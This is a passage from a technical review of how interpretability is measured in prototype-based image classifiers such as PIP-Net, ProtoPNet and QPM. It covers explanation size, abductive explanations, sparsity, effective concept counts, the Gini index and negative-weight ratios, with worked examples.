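The original ResNet model had 731 relevant prototypes out of 2,048, and an average image contained 12 of them. If the unused prototypes appeared as often as the relevant ones, a count without the weight check would come to 12 × 2,048/731, or about 34. That assumption is untested, but on this estimate the missing check raises the figure from 12 to about half of 68, and something else must account for the rest.

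The studies also used different feature grids. Nauta and colleagues enlarged the grid to 28 × 28 patches for ResNet and 26 × 26 for ConvNeXt, while Schlinge and colleagues kept 7 × 7 for all models to make the comparison fairer. If each patch belonged to exactly one prototype, an image could contain at most 49 prototypes on the 7 × 7 grid, 676 on the 26 × 26 grid and 784 on the 28 × 28 grid. The averages reported for the QuanProto models, 68 to 71, exceed 49, so some patches in these models must be divided between several prototypes.

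Counts can be much higher when several prototypes share a patch. Up to nine prototypes can each have more than 0.1 of one patch, so the limit under the absolute rule rises to 9 × 49 = 441. The coarse grid may encourage this sharing, because its patches don't overlap and one of them can easily contain both a wing and a branch. Nauta and colleagues chose the finer grid because training can match its patches better. In the first version of their preprint, Schlinge and colleagues attributed PIP-Net's accuracy being about 8% lower than in the original paper to the coarser grid, but they did not connect the grid with local size. Neither group measured the grid's effect on local size.

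That version explained the steady local size by saying that it depends mostly on the initial number of prototypes. The revised version drops this explanation and emphasizes that the local size is small relative to the global size, which is less convincing for NICO and AwA2. The data can't confirm or rule out the original explanation, because the initial number of prototypes and the grid were the same on all four datasets.

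PIP-Net's training procedure offers a reason to take the first explanation seriously. One of its penalties is meant to keep the model from assigning every patch to the same prototype. It adds up each prototype's presence scores over a batch of training images and grows if the total is close to zero, which encourages every prototype to appear at least once per batch. In the main training phase, the original batches held 64 images. If all 2,048 prototypes appear in a batch, its images contain at least 2,048/64 = 32 prototypes on average, whatever they show. With batches of 32 images, the minimum would be 64.

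The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the original local sizes, which count only relevant prototypes. If each relevant prototype appears at least once per batch, the average local size is at least the global size divided by 64.

| Original PIP-Net | Global size | Global size ÷ 64 | Reported local size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CUB | 731 | 11.4 | 12 |
| ConvNeXt, CUB | 495 | 7.7 | 10 |
| ResNet, Cars | 669 | 10.5 | 11 |
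| ConvNeXt, Cars | 515 | 8.0 | 9 |
| ResNet, Pets | 346 | 5.4 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt, Pets | 172 | 2.7 | 4 |

All six reported values lie slightly above the minimum. The match could be partly a coincidence, because the penalty is not a strict requirement and the reported values come from test images. Still, it suggests that PIP-Net's local size reflects the training settings as well as the number of parts needed to recognise a bird. Training the same model with several batch sizes would be a simple way to test this.

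Until someone runs such a test, the figures of 12 and 68 shouldn't appear in the same column of a comparison, because 12 includes only prototypes that can influence a class score, while 68, if the code follows the printed formula, includes every prototype the network detects. The same concern applies to the QuanProto quality measures that use the five highest-scoring prototypes. If the ranking also ignores class weights, some of those five may not affect the decision.

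### How many prototypes settle the prediction

All of these rules count what the model found in an image, but as the toy bird classifier showed, the prototypes on such a list may not be enough to determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with abductive latent explanations. Such an explanation is a set of facts about an image's internal representation that guarantees the prediction, meaning that every image for which those facts hold gets the same class. "Latent" refers to the internal representation, and "abductive" is the formal logic term for reasoning from a result back to conditions that would produce it.

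Their example is a classifier for two kinds of penguin. One photograph gives the following scores:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 to 47. An explanation that gives only the top prototype would be "royal beak, 8", which also means that no other prototype scored higher. Soria and colleagues call this explanation misleading because it also fits an image with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, in which the emperor wins by 137 to 115.

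Their simplest algorithm is the procedure already sketched for the bird classifier. In full, it works like this:

1. Add the highest-scoring prototype that is not yet on the list.
2. Treat the score of every unlisted prototype as unknown, somewhere between zero and the lowest score on the list.
3. For each rival class, construct the worst case. Unlisted prototypes that favour the rival get the highest score they could have, and those that favour the predicted class get zero.
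4. If the predicted class still wins, rule out that rival.
5. Stop when no rivals remain. Otherwise return to the first step.

For the penguin, the first round lists only the royal beak. In the worst case, the emperor beak, the neck patch and the black back all score 8 and the crests score 0. The emperor wins by 216 to 120, so the explanation is insufficient. The second round adds the neck patch at 3, and no unlisted prototype can now exceed 3. The worst case becomes 95 to 81 in favour of the royal penguin, so two prototypes are enough.

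The second prototype on the list is evidence for the emperor penguin, and is included because its low score limits the scores of all those below it. A user who reads the list as "reasons for royal penguin" would misunderstand it. For this photograph, the local size is 1 for the top-prototype display, 2 for the sufficient list, 3 when counting prototypes for the predicted class, and 5 under both threshold rules.

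Soria and colleagues also developed methods that use the geometry of the internal representation. If a patch is very close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second one, the patch can't be close to the second. The triangle inequality puts limits on the unknown distance. A related method treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch must lie where the spheres intersect, so each new sphere can narrow down its position. After finding a sufficient explanation, these methods try to remove its entries one by one, so that every remaining entry is necessary.

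Each entry is a pair of one patch and one prototype, so the number of entries cannot be compared directly with a number of prototypes. For example, a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches has 98,000 possible pairs.

### Measured sizes of sufficient explanations

The 2025 experiments used ProtoPNets that started with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes the simplest algorithm had to list.

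| Dataset | Initial prototypes | All predictions | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
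| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The average is above ten on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations that show ProtoPNet's ten highest-scoring prototypes are misleading in their sense. Averages alone aren't enough to establish "nearly all", because many Cars images could need fewer than ten prototypes even though the average for correct predictions is 12.3. The conclusion is much safer for CUB and CIFAR-100.

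Incorrect predictions need longer lists than correct ones, more than eleven times as long on Cars. This makes sense because when a model is wrong, another class often scores nearly as high, and ruling that class out takes more information. The researchers suggest using explanation size as a sign of uncertainty. The gap is even larger for the geometric methods. On CUB, the triangle inequality needed about 671 pairs for correct predictions, but all 98,000 for incorrect ones.

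They acknowledge that people can't make much use of explanations this large, but they see the size as a finding about prototype networks, which need many components before an explanation guarantees anything. That is partly fair, but the size also reflects how demanding the guarantee is. The algorithm allows every unlisted prototype to take its worst possible value at once, even in combinations that no photograph could produce. Although its list is always sufficient, a shorter one might be enough for all real images.

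In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues applied the same top-down algorithm to more designs. TesNet compares patches and prototypes by the angle between them, and the Gaussian variant of ProtoPNet represents a prototype as a probability distribution. The results on CUB, with standard deviations across images, were:

| Model | Prototypes needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 18 ± 38 | 82.7% |
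| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | 86.8% |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | 82.5% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 ± 211 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 83.9% |

PIP-Net needs the fewest prototypes, which agrees with its small local size in the original paper. Its standard deviation is twice its mean, so a minority of images must need far more than 18. ProtoPNet's average was 239 in the earlier paper and 314 in this one, at almost the same accuracy, so differences this large between models may not be meaningful.

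For PIP-Net, Soria and colleagues also designed an algorithm that exploits its many zero weights. It starts with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. It then treats all other prototypes as fully present and adds the ones that most reduce the strongest rival's score. On Pets, this cut the average from 131 prototypes to 30. On CUB, it did worse than the top-down list, needing 28% of the model's prototypes compared with 2.3%. Another method relies on a patch's values summing to one, so if one prototype takes up 0.9 of a patch, the others can share at most 0.1. This produced 190 pairs on Pets.

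The original PIP-Net allows a simpler guarantee. Its wider local explanation lists every relevant prototype with a score above 0.1, and the rest don't affect the class scores. If the user knows that the list is complete, the 10 prototypes on an average bird photograph determine all 200 class scores and therefore the prediction. The 4 prototypes for the predicted class aren't enough, because they don't determine the other classes' scores. The top-down algorithm needs more than 10 partly because it doesn't assume that unlisted prototypes are absent and goes through prototypes in order of score, including those with no weight.

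Soria and colleagues advise caution in comparing absolute sizes across designs, since the models have different numbers of prototypes and different grids. They prefer relative size, which divides an explanation's size by that of the largest one the method could produce. ProtoPool does badly by that measure because its 67 prototypes are 30.5% of a small pool, while ProtoPNet's 314 are only about 16% of 2,000. Relative size is useful for studying architectures, but someone reading the explanations still has far fewer prototypes to look at with ProtoPool.

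### Short explanations from models that use everything

A guarantee against every possible value of the unlisted prototypes is one definition of what is enough, and *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun et al., 2024) uses a less demanding one. Its Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) applies to models that sort cases into a positive and a negative class, such as a model that flags risky loan applicants. SEV compares the case in question with a fixed reference case from the negative class, such as a typical applicant the model does not flag.

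SEV has two versions. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the flagged applicant's values for the model to flag the reference too. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the flagged applicant's features that must change to the reference's values for the model to stop flagging the applicant.

The penguin classifier illustrates both. Let "royal" be the positive class, and let the reference be an invented emperor penguin with scores of 8, 8, 3, 0 and 0, in the order of the table. Resetting the photographed royal penguin's royal beak score from 8 to 0 is enough to change its class to emperor. The royal score drops to 35, below the emperor score of 47, so SEV⁻ is 1. Copying the photograph's royal beak score into the reference still leaves the emperor score ahead, 181 to 95. The photograph's low scores for the emperor beak and the neck patch must also be copied, which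 lowers the emperor score to 61, so SEV⁺ is 3. A different reference could give different values.

Sun and colleagues measured SEV on German Credit, a dataset with 20 features per loan applicant, using four standard models that they had not optimised for it. The averages over ten divisions of the data into training and test sets were:

| Model | Accuracy | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a penalty that favours zero weights (L1) | 74% | 1.00 | 1.29 |
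| Logistic regression with a penalty that only shrinks weights (L2) | 73% | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Neural network | 76% | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| Boosted decision trees | 75% | 1.10 | 1.58 |

The last three models used up to all 20 features, yet changing one or two was usually enough to change a decision. A model can therefore have a large global explanation but short explanations for individual decisions.

SEV is so much smaller than the abductive explanations because it treats everything else about the case as known. It counts the few features that separate this applicant from the reference, while an abductive explanation has to hold for any values of the features it omits. The loan models also had only 20 features. It is an open question whether a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes would have an equally low SEV, and the answer would depend on which bird is used as the reference.

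## Sparsity: what fraction of the class weights is zero

Sparsity is the percentage of class weights that are zero. A PIP-Net with 768 possible prototypes and 200 bird species has 153,600 class weights. Nauta and colleagues report that 99.3% of them are zero after training, which leaves about a thousand nonzero weights to read.

In the form that Schlinge and colleagues use,

sparsity = (number of weights *w* with |*w*| ≤ 0.001) / (total number of weights)

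The threshold is useful because training often leaves a weight at a value like 0.00002 instead of exactly zero. Nauta and colleagues use the same cut-off, but PIP-Net replaces every weight below it with zero, so the weights counted as zero have no effect on any class score. In QuanProto the threshold affects only the count, so a ProtoPNet weight of 0.0009 counts as zero but still contributes to the class score. One such weight has little effect, but a thousand of them, on prototypes with a similarity score of 1, would add 0.9 to the class score, almost as much as one such prototype with a weight of 1.

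The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the similarity scores. If a designer multiplied every similarity score by 10,000 and divided every weight by 10,000, all class scores would stay the same, but a weight of 1 would become 0.0001 and the sparsity would rise to 100%. In practice, PIP-Net's similarity scores have a maximum of 1 and ProtoPNet's can exceed 6, so the same threshold is not equally strict for both.

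### ProtoPNet: a penalty on weights to other classes

ProtoPNet's weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. In the last training stage, which adjusts only the weights, Chen and colleagues minimise

classification loss + λ × (sum of |*w*| over all pairs of a prototype and a class it does not belong to)

The added term is an L1 penalty, with strength λ, on the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own. Chen and colleagues wanted these weights near zero so that the model would rely less on negative reasoning. The weights to a prototype's own class have no penalty, so they normally stay well above zero.

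An L1 penalty produces many zeros because its pull toward zero does not weaken as a weight shrinks. Suppose, as an invented example, that λ is 0.01 and that a certain weight lowers the classification loss by 0.004 for every unit of its size. Each unit adds 0.01 to the penalty, which is more than it takes off the loss, so the best size is zero. A squared penalty produces many small weights instead, because its pull weakens as the weight shrinks. With a penalty of 0.01*w*², the pull is 0.02*w*, which falls to 0.004 when the weight reaches 0.2, so the weight would settle there.

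The sparsity that Schlinge and colleagues report for ProtoPNet depends partly on the starting weights they chose. They could not reach the intended sparsity when the weights to other classes started at −0.5, so they started them at 0.

### PIP-Net: a logarithm and a cut-off

PIP-Net has no explicit penalty on its weights. Its zeros come from the way training turns class scores into probabilities, together with a cut-off. According to the supplement by Nauta and colleagues, the main training phase works like this:

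1. All weights start close to 1. Every prototype counts for every class, and the sparsity is 0%.
2. For each batch of images, the model computes the class scores and applies the logarithm already described, log(*o*² + 1), followed by a softmax.
3. The classification loss compares these probabilities with the correct class, and an update adjusts the weights. After the first three of 60 passes through the data, the updates also adjust the network, so the prototypes can adapt to the shrinking table.
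4. Any weight below 0.001 becomes zero. This step also rules out negative weights.

With an ordinary softmax, further training can reduce the loss only slightly once the probability of the correct class is close to 1, as the earlier example with class scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 showed. An ordinary softmax also depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose that a prototype for sky adds 1 to each score in that example. The differences stay the same, so the probability of the correct class stays at 0.983, and removing the sky weights would not reduce the loss. With the logarithm, the same addition lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.85 to 0.78, so smaller sky weights would reduce the loss.

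The next table shows how strongly the loss pushes each of the original class scores up or down, which follows from differentiating the loss.

| Class score | Ordinary softmax | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (wrong class) | 0.005 down | 0.047 down |
| 6.5 (correct class) | 0.017 up | 0.046 up |
| 2.1 (wrong class) | 0.012 down | 0.082 down |

Under the ordinary softmax, the upward and downward pushes always cancel. With the logarithm, the downward pushes here total 0.129, nearly three times the upward push. Over many images, a weight that mostly adds to wrong classes shrinks until it falls below 0.001.

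Sparsity rises within a few passes through the data, which Nauta and colleagues attribute to the pretrained prototypes. The last passes mainly improve purity. Nauta and colleagues give no sparsity figure for a PIP-Net trained with an ordinary softmax, so it is hard to say how much the logarithm adds to the sparsity produced by the cut-off.

Nauta and colleagues didn't use an existing pruning method because many such methods require the user to choose the sparsity in advance, and many prune a network only after training it. They wanted the task to determine how many weights remain, and the prototypes to keep adapting as weights dropped to zero.

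### The number of classes sets the baseline

A sparsity of 99% sounds impressive, but a model with many classes gets there almost automatically. Take *M* prototypes and *K* classes, and let every prototype have a non-zero weight for exactly one class. The table then has *M* × *K* weights, of which *M* are non-zero, so

sparsity = 1 − *M*/(*M* × *K*) = 1 − 1/*K*

Sparsity doesn't depend on the number of prototypes when each prototype has a nonzero weight for only one species. A bird classifier with 200 prototypes and one with 20,000 would then both have a sparsity of 99.5%.

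| Number of classes | Example | Sparsity with one class per prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A benign or malignant tumour | 50% |
| 10 | NICO animals | 90% |
| 37 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | 97.3% |
| 200 | CUB | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals | 99.9% |

If each prototype has a nonzero weight for *c* of the *K* classes on average, the sparsity is 1 − *c*/*K*. On CUB, which has 200 species, a model whose prototypes are each used for ten species has a sparsity of 95%. A tumour model with two classes cannot exceed 50% if it uses all its prototypes, however clear its explanations are. Comparisons of sparsity between datasets with different numbers of classes should therefore include each dataset's baseline of 1 − 1/*K*, the sparsity when each prototype is used for only one class.

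For ProtoPNet, the baseline is also the sparsity that training would reach if its penalty worked perfectly. Every weight between a prototype and another class would be zero, and every weight between a prototype and its own class would remain, so the sparsity on CUB would be exactly 99.5%.

Sharing prototypes between classes lowers sparsity, but it can make the global explanation much shorter. ProtoPool partly avoids this loss of sparsity because its classification layer has one row per slot, and each slot belongs to one class. With ten slots for each of 200 species, and each slot counting only for its own species, the sparsity is 99.5%. If we describe the same classifier by listing its 202 prototypes against the 200 species, with ten different prototypes per species, 2,000 of the 40,400 entries are non-zero, and the sparsity is 95%.

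### Unused prototypes add zeros

Adding the unused slot for a webbed foot to the toy bird classifier adds two zero weights and raises its sparsity from 33% to 50%. With a hundred unused slots, the sparsity would be 98%, but a reader would still have four non-zero weights to look at.

PIP-Net starts with more prototypes than it needs, so this matters for its published figures. These are the numbers for CUB:

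| | PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | PIP-Net, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Possible prototypes | 768 | 2,048 |
| Weights in the table | 153,600 | 409,600 |
| Reported sparsity | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Non-zero weights | about 1,075 | about 1,229 |
| Range that rounding allows | 998 to 1,152 | 1,024 to 1,434 |
| Global size | 495 | 731 |

The ResNet version's sparsity is 0.4 percentage points higher, but this is not evidence that its list of non-zero weights is shorter. The list is probably longer, although the percentages are reported to only one decimal place, so the ranges of possible lengths overlap and the two lists could be about equally long.

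Nauta and colleagues explain in the supplement that the ResNet version usually has slightly higher sparsity because it starts with more prototypes, and so more weights.

Two separate properties thus feed into the percentage:

sparsity = 1 − (share of prototypes in use) × (average number of classes per used prototype) / *K*

On CUB, the ConvNeXt version uses 64% of its prototypes, and each is linked to about 2.2 species. The ResNet version uses 36%, and each is linked to about 1.7. A change in sparsity could come from the share of prototypes used or from the number of species linked to each, and only the latter changes how many links a reader has to follow for a given prototype.

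On the Pets dataset, the ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net has a sparsity of 99.4%, well above the 97.3% baseline for 37 breeds. This is possible only because most of its prototypes are unused. A sparsity that rounds to 99.4% means that between 156 and 185 of the 28,416 weights are non-zero. Each of the 172 used prototypes needs at least one non-zero weight, so nearly every used prototype must count for only one breed, even though PIP-Net's design allows them all to be shared.

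### Counting non-zero weights per class

A user who wants to know how the model recognises a cardinal needs the weights for that class, and a count of them answers the question more directly than a percentage. Work on concept bottleneck models uses such a count. These models first predict a set of concepts with names, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then compute the class from the concept scores alone. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

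NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes)

The toy classifier has four non-zero weights and two classes, so its NEC is 2, with or without the webbed foot. NEC also equals the share of non-zero weights multiplied by the number of concepts, so published sparsities can be converted to NEC. On CUB, PIP-Net has an NEC of about 5.4 with ConvNeXt and 6.1 with ResNet.

Sparsity figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared. Srivastava and colleagues describe their final layer as having a high sparsity of 0.2%, meaning that 0.2% of its weights are not zero. PIP-Net instead counts the weights that are zero, which would make the same layer's sparsity 99.8%.

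NEC is an average, so a value of 5 does not mean that every class uses five concepts. It also doesn't limit how many different concepts the model uses in total. The classes could all use the same five concepts or use five thousand between them, and the global explanation would be much larger in the second case.

Srivastava and colleagues proposed NEC partly because accuracy can be misleading when a model has many concepts. Concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, a problem known as information leakage. To study it, they replaced the trained concepts with random ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the numbers that describe the image inside the network. They proved that a linear classifier on these random concepts approximates any linear classifier on the original numbers more closely as the number of concepts grows. The average error is zero once there are at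 least as many random concepts as original numbers.

For example, suppose the network represents an image with two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the random concepts are *x* = *a* + 2*b* and *y* = 3*a* + *b*. The final layer can recover both numbers exactly, since *a* = (2*y* − *x*)/5 and *b* = (3*x* − *y*)/5. A classifier can therefore do anything with *x* and *y* that it could do with *a* and *b*, even if *x* and *y* have arbitrary labels such as "red wing" and "hooked beak".

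In experiments on CIFAR-10, random concepts came close to the best accuracy when the model could use many of them per class, and their accuracy dropped quickly as the limit tightened. The results at an NEC of 5 depend on the underlying network:

| Dataset and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
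| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

LF-CBM is an earlier concept bottleneck model that also works without human concept labels, and CLIP is a network trained on images with captions. In the middle row, random concepts beat a real concept model by 15 points with only five non-zero weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a small NEC controls leakage, but this result shows that five weights per class can still allow plenty of it. A low count limits how much a reader has to look at, but it doesn't establish whether the concepts mean what their labels suggest.

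The theorem doesn't carry over directly to prototype models, because computing a similarity score involves more than a weighted sum. But the warning still applies, so high accuracy with many prototypes is weak evidence that the displayed patches explain the decisions.

### Why hiding weights is not the same as removing them

A simpler way to get a short list is to train a dense model and display only its largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which was trained to an NEC of 5. It changed 49% for LF-CBM, which had no such limit, and 81% and 98% for two other concept models. The five largest weights were therefore a poor guide to how those last three models made predictions.

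Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, had found much the same in ordinary classifiers. They left a trained network's features unchanged and replaced only the final layer, fitting the new one with an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a squared one. Gradually weakening the penalty gives a series of layers, from one with no weights to a dense one, and a designer can pick any of them. Wong et al. picked the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

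On ImageNet, reducing the features per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30 lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The gap between the layers was much larger when Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, with accuracy at 69.8% for the sparse layer and 58.5% for the dense one. When they removed those ten weights instead, the sparse layer's accuracy was 10.8% and the dense layer's was 55.2%. A user who looked only at the dense layer's top ten would therefore have missed features that could do nearly as well on their own.

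Sparsifying lowered accuracy more on a dataset of ten kinds of scenes, from 83.3% to 77.4%. On that dataset, the dense layer was as accurate with only its ten largest weights per class as with all of them, and nearly as accurate with only the remaining weights. Many of its features evidently carried the same information.

A short list of nonzero weights can make a classifier's faults easier to find. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of a toxic comment. With a sparse final layer, they could see that identity words were prominent among the features that counted against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to a toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just enough for the model to classify it as non-toxic.

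### Classifiers with five features per class

Wong and colleagues left the network's features unchanged, which lowers accuracy when each class uses very few of them. With five features per class, their method reaches only 78.0% accuracy on CUB and 58.0% on ImageNet, according to a comparison in *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). It also needs 809 different features for the bird classes in CUB, because nothing encourages classes to share features.

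QPM fixes both numbers by selecting 50 of a network's 2,048 features and assigning exactly five to each class, with a weight of 1 for those five and 0 for the rest. An optimisation program searches for the best selection and assignment together. It favours features that correlate with their classes, respond to small regions of the image and differ from one another, and no two classes can have the same five. The network then trains again with these weights fixed, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it. The weights work in the same way as a prototype model's, although QPM's features are not quite prototypes, because the model averages each feature over the whole image and does not tie it to a training patch.

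Because every class has five equal weights, a reader can compare classes directly. A QPM trained on ImageNet gives Rottweilers and Dobermans four features in common and tells them apart only by the head. It confuses the two breeds when the head is hidden, as one would expect from the table.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) extends the design by requiring many pairs of similar classes to share four of their five features, so that more classes have a close neighbour that differs in one feature. It also adds a training term that encourages all five features of the correct class to activate and the other 45 to stay inactive. On CUB, this term reduced the share of features active in an average test image from 40% to 22%, or from about 20 features to 11, without lowering accuracy. The number of active features is close to local size and cannot be read from the table of weights.

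All models in the next table use ResNet-50. The feature counts and sparsities are for CUB. All the sparsities except PIP-Net's can be calculated from the feature counts.

| Model | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, Cars | Accuracy, ImageNet | Features used | Non-zero weights per class | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0% |
| Sparse layer, unchanged features | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 | 5 | 99.8% |
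| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | not reported | 731 | about 6 | 99.7% |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 50 | 5 | 90% |

QPM and CHiQPM are much less sparse than PIP-Net on CUB because they have so few features, each used by 20 species on average. They still have slightly fewer non-zero weights, 1,000 compared with PIP-Net's estimated 1,229, and a reader has to learn 50 features instead of 731. On ImageNet, CHiQPM's accuracy is within a percentage point of the dense network's.

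The QPM paper lists 12 features per class for PIP-Net on CUB and 11 on Cars, which match PIP-Net's local sizes. The published sparsities imply about 6 non-zero weights per class on CUB and about 4 on Cars, so PIP-Net's count is closer to those of the other sparse models than the paper suggests.

Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that PIP-Net has a more serious problem. When a model has many features and few weights per class, its features turn into detectors for whole classes and the explanation becomes circular, as in "the bird is a cardinal because the cardinal feature is present." In their measurements on Cars, 37% of an average PIP-Net feature's activation came from a single class, compared with 3.5% for QPM. In an extreme case, a sparse layer on top of a ResNet-50 with newer pretrained weights reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class. An NEC of 1.1 is about as compact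 as an explanation can be, but here it mostly shows that the network had already done the classification before the final layer.

The sparsity figures support part of this objection, since each PIP-Net prototype is used for only about one or two classes. But a prototype used for one class can still show a real part. If only one species in the dataset has a red wing, a red-wing prototype should have one non-zero weight. PIP-Net's high purity with ConvNeXt suggests that many of its prototypes do show real parts. QPM's fixed count also has a drawback. Every class gets five features whether it needs two or nine, so the count doesn't indicate how hard the class is to recognise.

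### Equal numbers of zeros, unequal weights

All the counts so far treat a weight of 0.01 and a weight of 5 alike. Researchers in signal processing have long had other measures, and Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen of them. They started from the idea that in a sparse list, a few entries hold most of the total. Since economists measure inequality of wealth in a similar way, four of the six criteria come from economics. For a list of weights, ignoring signs, they are:

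| Criterion | What should happen | Does the share of exact zeros comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Shifting some of a large weight to a smaller one lowers sparsity | No |
| Scaling | Multiplying all weights by the same number changes nothing | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to all weights lowers sparsity | Not always |
| Cloning | Repeating the whole list changes nothing | Yes |
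| Bill Gates | Letting one weight grow enormously raises sparsity | No |
| Babies | Adding a zero raises sparsity | Yes |

Hurley and Rickard assessed the number of zeros, which fails Cloning because it doubles when the list does. Dividing by the length of the list, as PIP-Net and QuanProto do, fixes that. The threshold of 0.001 then breaks Scaling, for the reason given at the start of this section. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, meets all six criteria. It is 0 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight holds everything. With the *N* weights sorted from smallest to largest,

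Gini index = 1 − 2 × sum over *k* of (*c*ₖ / total) × (*N* − *k* + ½) / *N*

where *c*ₖ is the *k*-th weight in that order. Consider two invented classes, each with ten possible prototypes:

| | Weights | Share of zeros | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Class B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 4.96 | 50% | 0.90 |

Classes A and B both have a sparsity of 50% and five non-zero weights. If all the prototypes are fully present, five contribute equally to the score of class A, while one supplies 99% of the score of class B. Someone reading the explanation for class B could ignore the other four prototypes and lose almost nothing. The Gini index reflects this difference.

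The Gini index would not solve the problem of unused prototypes, however. Hurley and Rickard require a sparsity measure to rise when zeros are added, which makes sense for a signal, where a zero is an entry with no energy. In an explanation, this means that unused prototypes raise the score even though no reader would have looked at them. If 90 unused prototypes join the list for class A, its Gini index rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and its share of zeros from 50% to 95%, although the explanation still has the same five parts. Dropping unused prototypes before calculating either measure avoids this.

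## Negative weights: what the ratio counts and why designers avoid them

Sparsity treats a weight of −2 and a weight of 2 alike, since neither is zero. The negative-positive reasoning ratio, or NPR, compares how many weights there are of each sign. Schlinge and colleagues define it with the same threshold that they use for sparsity:

NPR = (number of weights *w* with *w* < −0.001) / (number of weights *w* with *w* > 0.001)

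They treat a lower ratio as better, on the grounds that decisions then rest on parts and not on absence.

A share is easier to picture than a ratio. If a model has *r* negative weights for every positive one, then

negative share of the non-zero weights = *r* / (1 + *r*)

| NPR | Negative share of the non-zero weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 49% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 199 | 99.5% |

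An NPR of 0.95 means that about half the weights are negative, not nearly all of them. Published NPRs are averages over several training runs, so converting them gives only an approximate share of negative weights. For example, two runs with NPRs of 0 and 1 average 0.5, which converts to 33%, but their actual shares of 0% and 50% average 25%.

### What the count leaves out

NPR does not depend on the size of the weights. Suppose a class has three weights of 1 and one negative weight, and similarity scores cannot exceed 1. The NPR is 0.33 whether the negative weight is −0.01, which can hardly affect the class score, or −10, which can outweigh the other three together.

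The ratio also does not reflect how often the prototypes occur. A weight of −2 on a webbed foot has no effect if none of the photographs shows one, but the same weight on foliage could lower the class score in most of them.

The ratio is undefined when no weight is positive. A version of the toy bird classifier could have only two non-zero weights, −2 between the blue tail and the cardinal and −2 between the red wing and the blue jay. For the cardinal photograph, with the wing at 0.9 and the tail at 0.05, the cardinal scores −0.1 and the blue jay −1.8. The classifier correctly predicts "cardinal" by negative reasoning alone, but its NPR is 2/0. The negative share is still defined, at 100%, which is one reason to report it instead.

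### How each design controls the sign

Most of ProtoPNet's weights start out negative. Only the weight from a prototype to its own class starts out positive, so a model for 200 bird species has an initial NPR of 199. Chen and colleagues keep these weights fixed during the first training stage because they help the network learn useful prototypes. Suppose a patch in a cardinal photograph has a similarity of 4 to a blue jay prototype. The starting weight of −0.5 takes 2 points off the cardinal's score, which increases the classification loss, so training moves the patch and the prototype apart. Cardinals have crests too, so a blue jay prototype that showed a crest would lower the cardinal score in every cardinal photograph. The blue jay's prototypes therefore tend towards features that cardinals lack.

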